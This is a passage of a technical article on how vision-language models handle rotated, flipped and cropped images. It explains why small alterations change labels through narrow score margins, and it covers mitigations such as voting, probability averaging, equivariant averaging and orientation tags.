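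The wording of the task could also confuse a model, but it is probably not the main problem. Rotating an image 90 degrees counter-clockwise is the same as rotating it 270 degrees clockwise, yet in one example GPT-4o's written reasoning described a photograph as rotated the first way but not the second. However, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same when the researchers measured the angles clockwise, and up to 40 labelled examples did not consistently help Qwen.

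Photographs tilted by arbitrary angles were harder. When asked for the angle in degrees, GPT-4o was off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 89, while random guessing would give an average error of 90. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) similarly scores detecting a rotation separately from estimating the angle, for objects turned about a vertical axis.

### Captions, depth maps and reasoning in words

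The researchers also gave the models extra information, including a caption, a map of how far away each part of the scene was, outlines of the objects, and a list of relations such as "cow left of farmer". They produced all of these from the turned photograph, so none directly revealed the answer.

For GPT-4o, the extra material mostly lowered accuracy at 90 degrees and raised it at 270. Depth maps took its score from 69 to 55 per cent at 90 degrees and from 19 to 26 per cent at 270. With all the extra material together, it scored 46 and 36 per cent, a slightly lower average than that of its original scores. Captions raised Qwen's score on upside-down photographs from 5 to 23 per cent but left its scores on sideways ones almost unchanged.

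One reason may be that the descriptions were unreliable. The lists of relations for upright and sideways versions of a photograph shared about a third of their entries, compared with 16 per cent for upright and upside-down versions. A sideways photograph of a rider should not produce "person above horse". The researchers suspect that the captioning model describes what such scenes usually contain, and a description like that would not reveal that the image had been turned.

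Reasoning step by step had a similar effect to the other aids, raising GPT-4.1's score at 90 degrees from 63 to 88 per cent but lowering it at 270 degrees from 19 to 3 per cent. Partly correct reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles that includes mental rotation, Qwen-7B described the correct kind of transformation in 61.1 per cent of cases but got the angle wrong or chose the wrong picture.

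Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it was given a grid showing the photograph in all four orientations and told to find the most familiar-looking version and work out the rotation from there. Its accuracy on the two quarter turns rose to 71 and 74 per cent, from 46 and 49 with step-by-step reasoning alone. The same grid did not raise GPT-4o's average over the quarter turns.

### Why voting works, and for which models

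A model that recognises upright and upside-down photographs can identify sideways ones indirectly. The software turns the photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model about each version separately, and subtracts the added turn from each answer:

vote = (answer − added turn) mod 360

The final answer is the most common vote. Whatever the original orientation, one of the four versions is upright and one is upside down. The next table shows an example for a photograph that starts at 270 degrees, using each model's typical answers.

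| Added turn | Resulting orientation | GPT-4o's answer | GPT-4o's vote | Qwen's answer | Qwen's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| 180 | 90 | 90 | 270 | 90 | 270 |
| 270 | 180 | 180 | 270 | 0 | 90 |

GPT-4o gets the right result by three votes to one, although its answer for the original photograph was wrong. Qwen's votes are tied because it classifies the upside-down version as upright. The measured results closely match this pattern. On the small set, GPT-4o scored between 80 and 88 per cent in every orientation, including 86 at 270 degrees, where it had scored 21 without voting. Qwen scored between 52 and 56 per cent throughout, about what tied votes would produce.

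Voting takes four requests for every photograph and works only if all turns are multiples of 90 degrees. Software could use the result of the vote to turn a photograph upright before labelling it.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on turned versions of 1,000 photographs from another collection raised its accuracy on upside-down photographs from 5 to about 80 per cent, but its scores for the two quarter turns kept moving in opposite directions. This would be expected if the model had learned to detect sideways pictures but not which way they were turned, because giving one answer more often raises the score for one quarter turn and lowers it for the other.

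The researchers suggest that the image encoder may not represent the difference well enough. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about left and right depend mainly on position information in the encoder, so the problem may also be that the language model has not learned to use that information to identify a turn.

### Contrastive models and descriptions of the change

Contrastive models can't answer questions in words, so a tester can check whether they recognize an image's orientation by comparing their scores for captions that do and don't mention it. In *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) applied 24 alterations, including four rotations and horizontal and vertical flips, to captioned photographs and added a description of the alteration to each caption. They tested three versions of CLIP and two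 of SigLIP, a similar model from Google.

A caption that describes the alteration should match the altered photograph better than the original photograph. In the models' scores it did so in only 41 to 47 per cent of cases, while random choice would give 50. When picking the right description from a list of 27, the models succeeded 2.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, while random choice would give 3.7.

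A third test seems to contradict this. Given an altered photograph, CLIP scored the caption describing the alteration above the plain caption in 98 to 99.6 per cent of cases. (The SigLIP models did so in 64 and 47 per cent.) But the differences in score were tiny, and Anis and colleagues did not run the same comparison on unaltered photographs. CLIP may simply give the longer caption a slightly higher score whatever the picture shows, which would explain the result even if it cannot detect the alteration. This explanation is more likely because CLIP failed the other two tests.

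The averages are weak evidence about rotation. Anis and colleagues count colour changes, processing effects, distortions and changes in sharpness as 100 per cent of the alterations, so rotated and mirrored photographs either contributed very little or were included in one of those categories.

### Matching turned symbols

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave models two pictures and asked whether turning the first would produce the second. It would in half the pairs, and in the other half the second picture was a turned version of something else. The pictures ranged from photographs of dogs and guitars to 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, including Greek, Tagalog and Tolkien's Tengwar. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The accuracies of four of the models were as follows.

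| Material | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 52.8 |
| Printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 56.0 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 |

People find this easy. Nine participants judged 60 pairs of characters, some from the Armenian and Malayalam scripts, without a mistake, and took less than three seconds per pair on average.

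Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiarity. The results for photographs and sketches support this, but the results for letters are less clear. Gemini did much better on printed English than on the 50 scripts, but worst on handwritten English. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on printed English and the 50 scripts.

The Qwen models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, which hid part of the pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.5 per cent of the correctly matched photographs. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose between two full statements instead, its accuracy rose to 90 per cent on printed English, 77 per cent on handwritten English and 65 per cent on the 50 scripts, which is the order that familiarity would predict. Gemini's scores hardly changed with the wording. Changes of size gave a similar result. All six models in the main comparison scored at least 95 per cent when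 matching English letters of different sizes, and between 74 and 83 per cent on the 50 scripts.

Familiarity could help because a model that can name the object in each picture only has to check whether the names agree, without comparing shapes. If it can't name a character, it must match the curves and angles. In the examples of its written reasoning, Gemini identified a turned C as a letter before confirming the rotation, but went through a Gujarati character stroke by stroke.

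The best support for this explanation comes from a training experiment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,729 sketches with descriptions that only named the object, such as "a sketch of a dog". They left the image encoder unchanged and included no examples of rotation. When tested on turned sketches afterwards, the model accepted 81.5 per cent of correct matches, up from 12.7 per cent before training, and still rejected every mismatched pair.

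A better test would pair different objects of the same kind, such as two different dogs, because a model that compared only names would wrongly accept them as a match. If many of the mismatched sketches were like this, the perfect rejection rate would be evidence against that explanation.

The six models also named the objects in these pairs almost perfectly, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted hardly any of the matches. But each pair included an unturned picture, and Qwen3-VL-8B could have taken the name from that one, so its result isn't clear evidence that a model can keep the label without recognising the turn.

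Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the encoders lose information about rotation. They trained a simple classifier to predict the angle between a character and its turned copy from their embeddings, choosing among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. It was right 83 per cent of the time with CLIP's embeddings, 78 per cent with SigLIP's and 83 per cent with those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

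CLIP's trouble with descriptions of rotation is therefore more likely to come from its training captions than from a lack of information in its embeddings. Captions on the web seldom mention which way up a picture is, so CLIP had few examples from which to learn to match orientation with words. The result doesn't show whether this explanation also holds for quarter turns, because the classifier never had to tell 90 degrees from 270.

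### Reading a turned string and predicting it

A model can also recognise the result of a turn without being able to work it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested this with strings of one to five characters made up of b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. A 180-degree turn exchanges b with q, d with p and 6 with 9, and it reverses the order:

turned(c₁c₂…cₙ) = ρ(cₙ)…ρ(c₂)ρ(c₁)

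where ρ is the exchange of characters. For example, 6b becomes q9. Nine small open models read pictures of 342 such strings, read pictures of the turned strings, and predicted the turned string from the original picture. The researchers then repeated the prediction task with the string typed into the prompt and no picture at all. Four of the models that read well had the following accuracy, in per cent.

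| Model | Reading the original | Reading the turned string | Predicting from the picture | Predicting from typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3 | 94.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2 | 96.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

The high scores for turned strings show that the models could read the right answer when the image displayed it. They don't show that the models can read upside-down writing, because a picture of 6b turned by 180 degrees looks like a picture of q9.

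The models' low scores still overstate how well they predict the turned strings, because six of the two-character strings, such as 69, stay the same after the turn. A model that copied the original string every time would score at least 1.8 per cent, and only MiniCPM-V-4.5 clearly beat that. Neither rewording the question nor stating the rule outright made a consistent difference. In many of the printed failures, the model reversed the order of the characters without turning the characters themselves, changing 6b to b6.

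The models still failed when the string was typed rather than shown in a picture, so the image encoder misreading the string or losing its orientation can't be the whole explanation. The models evidently have trouble carrying out the transformation or understanding the question. The typed question was more ambiguous than the one about a picture, because "rotating" a string in programming often means moving characters from one end to the other. The models may therefore fail the two versions for partly different reasons.

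Wang and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B for signs of the missing answer. When the model was predicting the turned result, its internal state resembled its state when it read the turned picture in response to a similarly worded question. In the last layers, however, the scores shifted towards the original string. The researchers infer that the model partly forms the turned result but does not output it. The states could also be similar simply because both conditions paired a picture of a short string with a question about rotation. Separating these explanations would require comparing the prediction state with the model's state when it reads the original picture in response to a question that mentions rotation.

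Another test used 68 pictures that look like something else upside down, including illustrations and lettering designed to be read both ways. When shown the turned picture, the models identified what it showed in 41 to 59 per cent of cases, but they predicted this from the original in only 9 to 26 per cent. When asked to choose the turned version from four candidates, they scored between 18 and 26 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

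The models had to reply with only the string, so these results don't show what a larger model could do if it wrote out the characters one at a time. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports higher scores for some larger models on a different mental-rotation task. With a 90-degree turn, accuracy ranged from 3.5 per cent for GLM to 40.1 per cent for Claude.

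## How a small internal change becomes a different label

Every crop, shift, flip or rotation changes the numbers inside a model, but the label usually stays the same. The label changes only if the alteration moves the candidate labels' scores relative to each other by more than the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the chosen label and the runner-up.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks CLIP whether a distant animal is a dog or a fox, and the cosine similarities are 0.262 for "dog" and 0.258 for "fox". (These numbers are invented.) To get probabilities, the software multiplies the similarities by 100, a factor that CLIP learned in training, and applies the softmax function. With two candidates this comes to

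P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100 × (s_dog − s_fox)))

where s is the similarity. The user then crops the picture slightly.

| | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "fox" | P(dog) | P(fox) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.262 | 0.258 | 60% | 40% | Dog |
| Crop | 0.259 | 0.261 | 45% | 55% | Fox |

Each similarity changed by only 0.003, about 1 per cent of its value. But they moved in opposite directions, so the gap between them changed by 0.006, and the margin was only 0.004. If both similarities had fallen by 0.03, ten times as much, the label would still be "dog" at 60 per cent. In general, the label switches from a to b when

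Δ_b − Δ_a > s_a − s_b

where Δ is the change in a candidate's score. The right-hand side is the margin. With a longer list of candidates, any one of them can meet this condition, so adding "jackal" and "coyote" gives the label more ways to change.

The same crop would not change the label of a clear picture. If a picture of a teapot scores 0.262 for "teapot" and 0.200 for "dog", the probability of "teapot" is 99.8 per cent, and narrowing the gap between the scores by 0.006 lowers it to 99.6 per cent.

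Generative models work the same way when a tester scores their options, except that the scores are log-probabilities. In the earlier example, "a vase" scored −4.5 and "two faces" scored −7.8. The margin of 3.3 makes "a vase" about 27 times as likely as "two faces".

### One word in a long answer

A model that writes out its reasoning makes a choice like this at every token, so an alteration to the image has many chances to change one. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give Qwen3-VL-8B two pictures of a robot that differ slightly in exposure. The model writes identical text for both until it writes "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. Either phrase would be fine, but the two answers diverge from there and end up predicting different actions.

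The researchers looked at where such answers split, using the gap between the two most likely next tokens as the margin. The margin was below 0.3 at 93.0 per cent of the 2,775 tokens where the model's choice differed between the two pictures, compared with 11.7 per cent of the 88,071 tokens where it didn't. So answers almost always split where the margin was small, but by these counts they split at only about one in five of the tokens with a margin below 0.3.

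Slight exposure changes altered 9.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's final answers to a set of physics questions and 21.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude had answered 91.8 per cent of the questions correctly with the original pictures, so even if all its wrong answers changed, at least 13.5 per cent of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Hosted models can answer identical requests differently, so exposure may not explain all of these changes. The rates for crops could be higher or lower.

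### How much narrow margins explain

Narrow margins seem to explain much of the instability but not all of it, because a model's confidence in its original answer only partly predicts which images are unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and stability under alterations to the image, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring this gives 0.58, so confidence accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation in stability.

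Changes to the text of a request show a similar pattern. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to yes-or-no questions mostly changes answers that had small margins to begin with. If m is the original margin in favour of "yes", the margin after the addition is roughly

m′ ≈ a·m + b

A value of a below 1 shrinks every margin, and a negative b moves every answer towards "no". A "yes" stays a "yes" only if its original margin m was greater than −b/a. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.4, for example, m must be greater than 0.5. It is unknown whether crops and flips follow such a simple rule.

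Shifting the butterfly picture by a few pixels made the probability of "yes" swing widely, which narrow margins alone don't explain. For an image like this, the label can change even when the original margin is wide, because the shift changes the scores by an unusually large amount.

A better account needs both quantities, the margin and the distance the scores move. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combine them in a "margin retention score". They compute it in four steps:

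1. Record the model's answer scores for a reference version of the question, and the margin g_k of the chosen answer over each rival k. Margins below 0.5 count as 0.5.
2. Take the hidden state, the list of numbers inside the language model at the end of the prompt, for the reference version and for the altered one, and subtract.
3. Multiply the difference by the sensitivity of each answer's score to each of those numbers. This gives a predicted change δ in every score.
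4. Work out how much of its margin the chosen answer is predicted to lose to the rival that gains most on it, average this over three layers, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1.

In symbols, with c as the chosen answer,

D = max over k of (δ_k − δ_c) / g_k, or 0 if this is negative

score = 1 / (1 + average D)

The score is 1 if the alteration doesn't reduce the chosen answer's margin, 0.8 if it reduces the margin by a quarter, and 0.5 if it eliminates the margin. The prediction assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, which is only approximately true. It got the direction of change right in 85 per cent of the cases where the margin fell or should have fallen according to the researchers' check.

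The test questions come from a set of 19,452 facts, such as which family a plant belongs to. Of these, 13,420 are about plants and animals and 6,032 are about landmarks. Each fact has a four-option question in six versions: the reference, a rewording, a closer photograph, a more distant photograph, a reordering of the options and a translation. The photographs are different pictures of the same thing, so they vary more than crops of one picture do.

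On four of the 15 models, the researchers tested how well the margin and the new margin retention score separate changed answers from unchanged ones. They report the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen changed answer as less stable than a randomly chosen unchanged one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The original margin and the type of alteration together reached 81.4 per cent, and adding the margin retention score raised this to 88.6. Among questions with similar margins, the margin retention score reached 79.3 per cent and the margin 58.0. This last comparison puts the margin at a disadvantage, because the questions were chosen for having nearly the same one, but it shows that the distance moved matters too.

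The score can't predict a change in advance, because it uses the model's internal state for the altered image. In a separate test, Shi, Li and colleagues scored each question on four of the alterations and checked the answers on the fifth. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the result was 18.0 percentage points higher for the most stable quarter of questions than for the least stable quarter.

On questions where a model had correctly identified the plant, animal or landmark in all three photographs, 3.0 to 6.7 per cent of its answers changed with the photograph, about the same as for the full set of questions. Failures to recognise the subject therefore don't explain all the changed answers.

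### Movement that doesn't reach the answer

An alteration can move a model's internal state a long way without changing the label, as when both of CLIP's similarities fall together. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared hundreds of sets of three inputs, each containing an original, an altered version that kept the answer, and another that changed it. At every layer, they measured the straight-line distance between the original's activations (the numbers a layer produces) and those of each altered version.

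On average, the alterations that changed the answer moved the activations further than those that didn't. This gap narrowed in the last layers, although the researchers had expected it to be large there because those layers lead directly to the answer. When they reworded the question instead of altering the image, the gap narrowed and then widened again near the end. The narrowing may occur because distance doesn't measure direction. A short move in one direction may be enough to switch the answer from "yes" to "no", while a longer move in another direction leaves it unchanged.

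Wani and colleagues measured the distance between a model's embeddings of the original and altered images to estimate how far the internal state moves. They expressed it as a percentage of the average distance for two unrelated images. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench were as follows.

| Alteration | Answer-change rate (%) | Internal movement (% of distance between unrelated images) |
|---|---|---|
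| Shift | 6.2 | 4 |
| Crop or pad | 6.5 | 5 |
| Rescaling | 7.9 | 5 |
| 30-degree tilt | 12.2 | 9 |
| Misleading text on the image | 19.2 | 78 |

Adding text moved the embeddings about 19 times as far as shifting the image did, but changed the answer only three times as often. The researchers conclude that a model can change a lot internally even when its answer stays the same. Their evidence is much stronger for added text than for crops and shifts, which moved the embeddings only slightly.

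Even for text, the 78 per cent figure is probably too high as a general estimate. It comes from embeddings of the model's free-form answers, so it includes changes in wording, and Qwen3-VL-2B was the smallest Qwen model tested. The equivalent figure for Gemma-3-4B is 18 per cent. In Qwen3-VL-2B, added text still had a much larger effect than the other alterations when measured before the model began to write.

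Only a small part of the movement affects the choice between answers. Shi, Li and colleagues split the movement into the part along directions that affect the four options' scores and the rest. For rewordings and new photographs, the first part made up 2.2 per cent of the squared movement. An even spread over all directions would have put only about 0.1 per cent there, because at most four of the more than 4,000 directions affect the scores.

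They also checked whether the same parts of the hidden state still supported the right answer after the input was altered. They divided the state into 64 blocks, estimated how much each block contributed to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, and measured how much these contributions overlapped between the original and altered versions. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane for both a reworded question and a closer photograph, and the right answer's lead held up in both cases. The overlap was 0.97 for the rewording but only 0.43 for the photograph.

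Correct answers with low overlap seem more likely to become wrong when the image is altered. The researchers took correct answers with matched confidence and applied repeated random alterations to the images. After 16 alterations, 97.7 per cent of the high-overlap answers had stayed correct throughout, compared with 89.3 per cent of the low-overlap ones.

Results are mixed on whether larger models are steadier. In Wani and colleagues' tests, the share of images on which at least one alteration changed the answer rose from 47 per cent for Gemma-3-4B to 67 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, although the larger model was more accurate. In the tests on facts about species and landmarks, by contrast, the average margin retention score rose from 0.770 for InternVL3.5-1B to 0.967 for the 38-billion-parameter version. The two studies used different models, questions and alterations, so either trend may be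 specific to its set-up.

### Stable because the picture hardly matters

If someone shows a model a photograph of a banana and asks what colour it is, the model would answer "yellow" even without the picture. It will therefore also answer "yellow" when the photograph is cropped, upside down or too blurred to make out, and will appear perfectly stable on a test. Such results are most misleading on benchmarks where many of the questions can be answered without looking at the picture.

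A model can also infer the answer from the rest of the scene. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Deleting 75 per cent of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model by only about 3 points. This small drop understates how much the models rely on the image, because the encoder had already mixed information from different patches and the remaining tokens still carried some of what the deleted ones showed.

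The researchers then changed the pictures themselves, using only questions about objects that were present. They blacked out the object along its outline, blacked out a whole box around it, or replaced it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
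| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The second column of results is the least convincing, because a black shape in the form of a baseball glove is still good evidence of a glove. Replacing the object is a stricter test. A glove that has become a teapot should get a "no", yet every model said "yes" at least a quarter of the time, presumably because a player on a baseball field usually has one. (Some of these answers could be right, if the picture contained a second glove.)

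Accuracy fell to near chance without an image, so expectations from language alone don't explain the results. The models use the image, but the general scene can be enough for them to answer correctly.

Measuring the margin reveals damage that comparing answers alone would miss. When the researchers removed or replaced the object, many of the answers stayed the same, but the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank. In the CLIP example, this would correspond to "dog" still being ahead, but by less.

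Expectations can also bias a model toward answering "no". Given a blank image, the Qwen3-VL model that Wani and colleagues tested on POPE answered "no" almost every time, and altering real images made it answer "no" more often. This corrected some false claims that an object was present but also made the model miss some real objects. The researchers treat the blank-image answer as the model's expectation from language, though "no" is also the correct answer because a blank image contains no objects. Either way, a model's score could improve on a test made up mainly of questions about absent objects even as it detected fewer of the objects that were present.

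### Stable answers and correct answers

Despite these exceptions, stable answers are more likely to be right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 per cent of NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88 per cent on questions where its answer stayed the same after every alteration to the image, and 91 per cent on the 43 per cent of questions where its answer also stayed the same after rewording and translation.

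Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report accuracy on unstable images, but it follows from their other figures. It is about 56 per cent if 71 per cent of images are stable, as one of their tables shows, or about 62 per cent if 64 per cent are stable, as another implies. NaturalBench questions have two possible answers, so on unstable images the model does only a little better than guessing at random.

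Stability in one model is also somewhat predictive of how other models behave. The correlation between two models' stable images ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and was highest for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Each of these correlations is weak, but the researchers combined the stability patterns of several small open models to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. They trained a simple classifier on three quarters of the questions and tested it on the rest.

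The classifier picked out 40 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, and 92 per cent of the answers it picked were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence, at the same 92 per cent precision, found only 21 per cent of the correct ones. Gemini's error rate was 18 per cent across all questions and 8 per cent on those the classifier picked. The classifier probably works because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. But if the test questions came from the 560 images that the researchers used for Gemini's other tests, there were only about 140 questions, and the comparison with Gemini's confidence is rough.

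A model can also be consistently wrong. It may mistake a life-size statue for a person in every crop, for example. On NaturalBench, 12 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stable answers were wrong, and because most images are stable, these wrong answers made up between 36 and 40 per cent of all its errors. Checking whether an answer changes would therefore miss more than a third of the model's mistakes.

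## Ways to reduce the errors and what they cost

A user can crop an image in several ways, ask the model about each version and take the most common answer. This can correct a wrong answer only if the answer changes between versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts with an error rate of 21 per cent on NaturalBench, and for about 8 per cent of all questions it gives the same wrong answer on every altered version tested. A vote over those versions therefore could not reduce its error rate below about 8 per cent.

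### Voting over several versions

Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and its errors on three crops of the same image are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If errors were independent, a majority vote over three versions of each image would cut a 10 per cent error rate to 2.8 per cent, for three times the computation. In practice, errors cluster on the same images. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 per cent of the versions of a quarter of the images, and never wrong on the rest. The average error rate is still 10 per cent, but a vote over three versions lowers it only to 8.8 per cent. A vote over nine lowers it to 6.7 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent if the errors were independent. This amount of clustering is realistic, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed about three in eight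 of its answers on the images that crops affected. If a model is wrong on more than half the versions of an image, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

A standard formula converts N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. In the example with clustering it is 1/3, so three votes count as 1.8 independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where eight attempts count as 2.6 if ρ is 0.3. N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, however many votes are added. The formula doesn't give the error rate directly, because it describes how much the vote count varies, but it explains why the tenth crop adds so little.

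Adding a vote from another developer's model may help more than adding another crop. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses the same formula to show that a large family of closely related models can amount to about one effective vote, while errors are less correlated between families. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, one model's stability on an image only weakly predicted another's, but weakly correlated stability does not necessarily mean weakly correlated errors.

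*Diversity Matters* (2026) reports that voting generally helps vision-language models more when their predictions depend less on one another. The exception was MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, on which the models scored only about 30 per cent on average. The researchers suspect that the models were often guessing, which makes the result of a vote unpredictable.

Mirrored copies can make voting fail when the question is about left and right. If someone asks which side of a plate a cup is on, and the software submits two ordinary crops and two mirrored ones, a model that answers correctly for every copy will produce a tie. The software could swap "left" and "right" in the answers for the mirrored copies before counting, much as the voting in *RotBench* subtracts the rotation added to each copy. But it would first have to identify the questions that need correcting, and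 a question about the time on a clock needs a different correction from one about which hand holds a racket. Cropping the image slightly, without mirroring it, avoids the problem unless something important is at the border.

### Averaging before the model chooses a word

Two finished sentences can't be averaged, but the probabilities behind each word can. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, give the model N altered versions of the image and question. At each step, the software averages the probability of every possible next token v:

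p̄(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ pᵢ(v)

It picks the token with the highest average, adds it to the answer for all N versions and repeats. Because the versions share one answer, a minor difference in wording can't make their answers diverge. Averaging also takes into account how probable the model finds each label, which a vote ignores. If the model gives "dog" 51 per cent on two versions and "fox" 95 per cent on a third, a vote gives "dog" and the average gives "fox".

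Averaging token probabilities over eight versions raised SmolVLM2-2.2B's mean score on nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 47.9. Voting at each token reached 46.6. Voting on the finished answers reached only 40.9, almost entirely because the score on one benchmark, AI2D, fell from 68.5 to 3.6. That drop looks more like a fault in extracting the answers than an effect of voting. Without AI2D, the mean is 45.5 for voting on finished answers and 45.2 for averaging token probabilities, so this experiment doesn't establish that either method is better.

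Altering the images contributed almost nothing to the gain. When Kaya and colleagues changed only the images, using small rotations, blur, noise and brightness changes, the mean score was 43.5, slightly below that of the unaided model. Changing only the text of the question gave 48.2, and changing both gave 48.3. Nearly half of the original 4.1-point gain also came from two benchmarks where the unaided model had scored zero, presumably because it was answering in the wrong format. These scores measure accuracy, so they might not reflect an improvement in stability, but they give little reason to expect that averaging over altered images will correct many wrong answers.

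Processing N versions takes less than N times as much time and memory as processing one if the hardware can process them together. Sixteen versions took 4.8 seconds per question instead of 1.4 and needed 1.9 times as much memory. Average accuracy levelled off at about sixteen versions, and on some benchmarks it fell as more versions were added. Averaging made the smallest model in the series less accurate on at least two benchmarks, from 65.1 to 59.4 per cent on questions about charts and from 56.7 to 53.3 per cent on text recognition.

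### Averaging over flips and quarter turns

If the altered versions form a complete set, averaging can guarantee that the output doesn't change. Let G contain the four quarter-turn positions of a square image and their mirror images, eight versions in all, and let f(gx) be a model's output for image x after alteration g. The averaged model is

F(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(gx), summed over every g in G

If the user first applies some alteration h from the same set, then

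F(hx) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(ghx) = (1/|G|) × Σ f(gx) = F(x)

because turning or mirroring all eight versions produces the same eight versions in a different order. The general form of the method, which Baltaji and colleagues call "equitune", also undoes each alteration in the output before averaging. This matters if the output is a map of the picture or a direction, but a label such as "teapot" needs no undoing.

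The guarantee doesn't extend to crops. Cropping removes pixels, so no later alteration can restore the original image, and a cropped image has a different set of possible crops from the original.

A label that stays the same when an image is turned or flipped can still be wrong. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023) applied the averaging to CLIP and found that randomly turning or flipping photographs reduced accuracy relatively little, but accuracy without further training was still poor. The average gives an upright photograph no more weight than a sideways one, which CLIP represents less well.

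The researchers got better results by keeping only the version that most closely matched one of the text labels. This method is also invariant, because the order of the eight versions doesn't affect which match is closest. It outperformed both averaging and plain CLIP with all four encoders they tested, on ImageNet-V2 photographs given random quarter turns and on those given random flips. This is probably because the upright version, which most resembles CLIP's training photographs, tends to produce the strongest match.

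Choosing the best match lets a wrong label win by scoring highly on only one version, a weakness that averaging doesn't share. With ordinary image classifiers, which have no text to match, the researchers used the classifier's own confidence to choose a version. This did worse than averaging, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to which way up a picture should be.

A third method trains a small network to weight the versions, so that an upright picture can count for more. After further training on CIFAR100, this method was usually the best of the three for CLIP, though choosing the best match worked better with one encoder. It took 46 to 66 per cent longer to run than plain averaging. For contrastive models, *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes MTA, which gives less weight to views whose embeddings are far from the others. MTA needs no retraining, but it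 depends on most of the views being good.

Averaging over eight versions requires eight passes through the image encoder. Baltaji and colleagues reduced this to six by averaging over the two mirror states with the image turned to a standard position, and separately over the four turns with the image in a standard mirror state. The standard position has to be repeatable but not necessarily upright, so a small network with random weights can choose it. Shifman and Weiss used the same idea when they chose a crop using a pattern of random numbers. Accuracy stayed close to that of the full average, but memory use fell by only 7 to 15 per cent, although the number of passes fell by 25 per cent.

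All of these methods erase differences that sometimes matter. A model that is invariant to all eight alterations must give b, d, p and q the same label and treat a 6 and a 9 as the same digit. Averaging over flips and turns is suitable for deciding whether a photograph shows a teapot, but not for reading a number plate.

### Turning the picture upright first

Restoring an image's original orientation avoids the errors caused by turning or mirroring it, provided that the software has a record of that orientation. Most cameras and phones store a photograph as the sensor recorded it and add an orientation tag, a number from 1 to 8 that specifies how to turn or mirror the image for display. A value of 1 means no change, 3 means a half turn and 6 means a quarter turn clockwise. If the preprocessing software ignores the tag, the model may receive a sideways photograph even though the user sees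 an upright one. Applying the tag before resizing the image takes almost no computation.

Screenshots and scans usually have no useful orientation tag, and some applications delete the tag when they save a copy of an image. The tag can also be wrong, for example when someone holds a phone flat above a document, because the phone can't use gravity to determine which edge of the page is the top.

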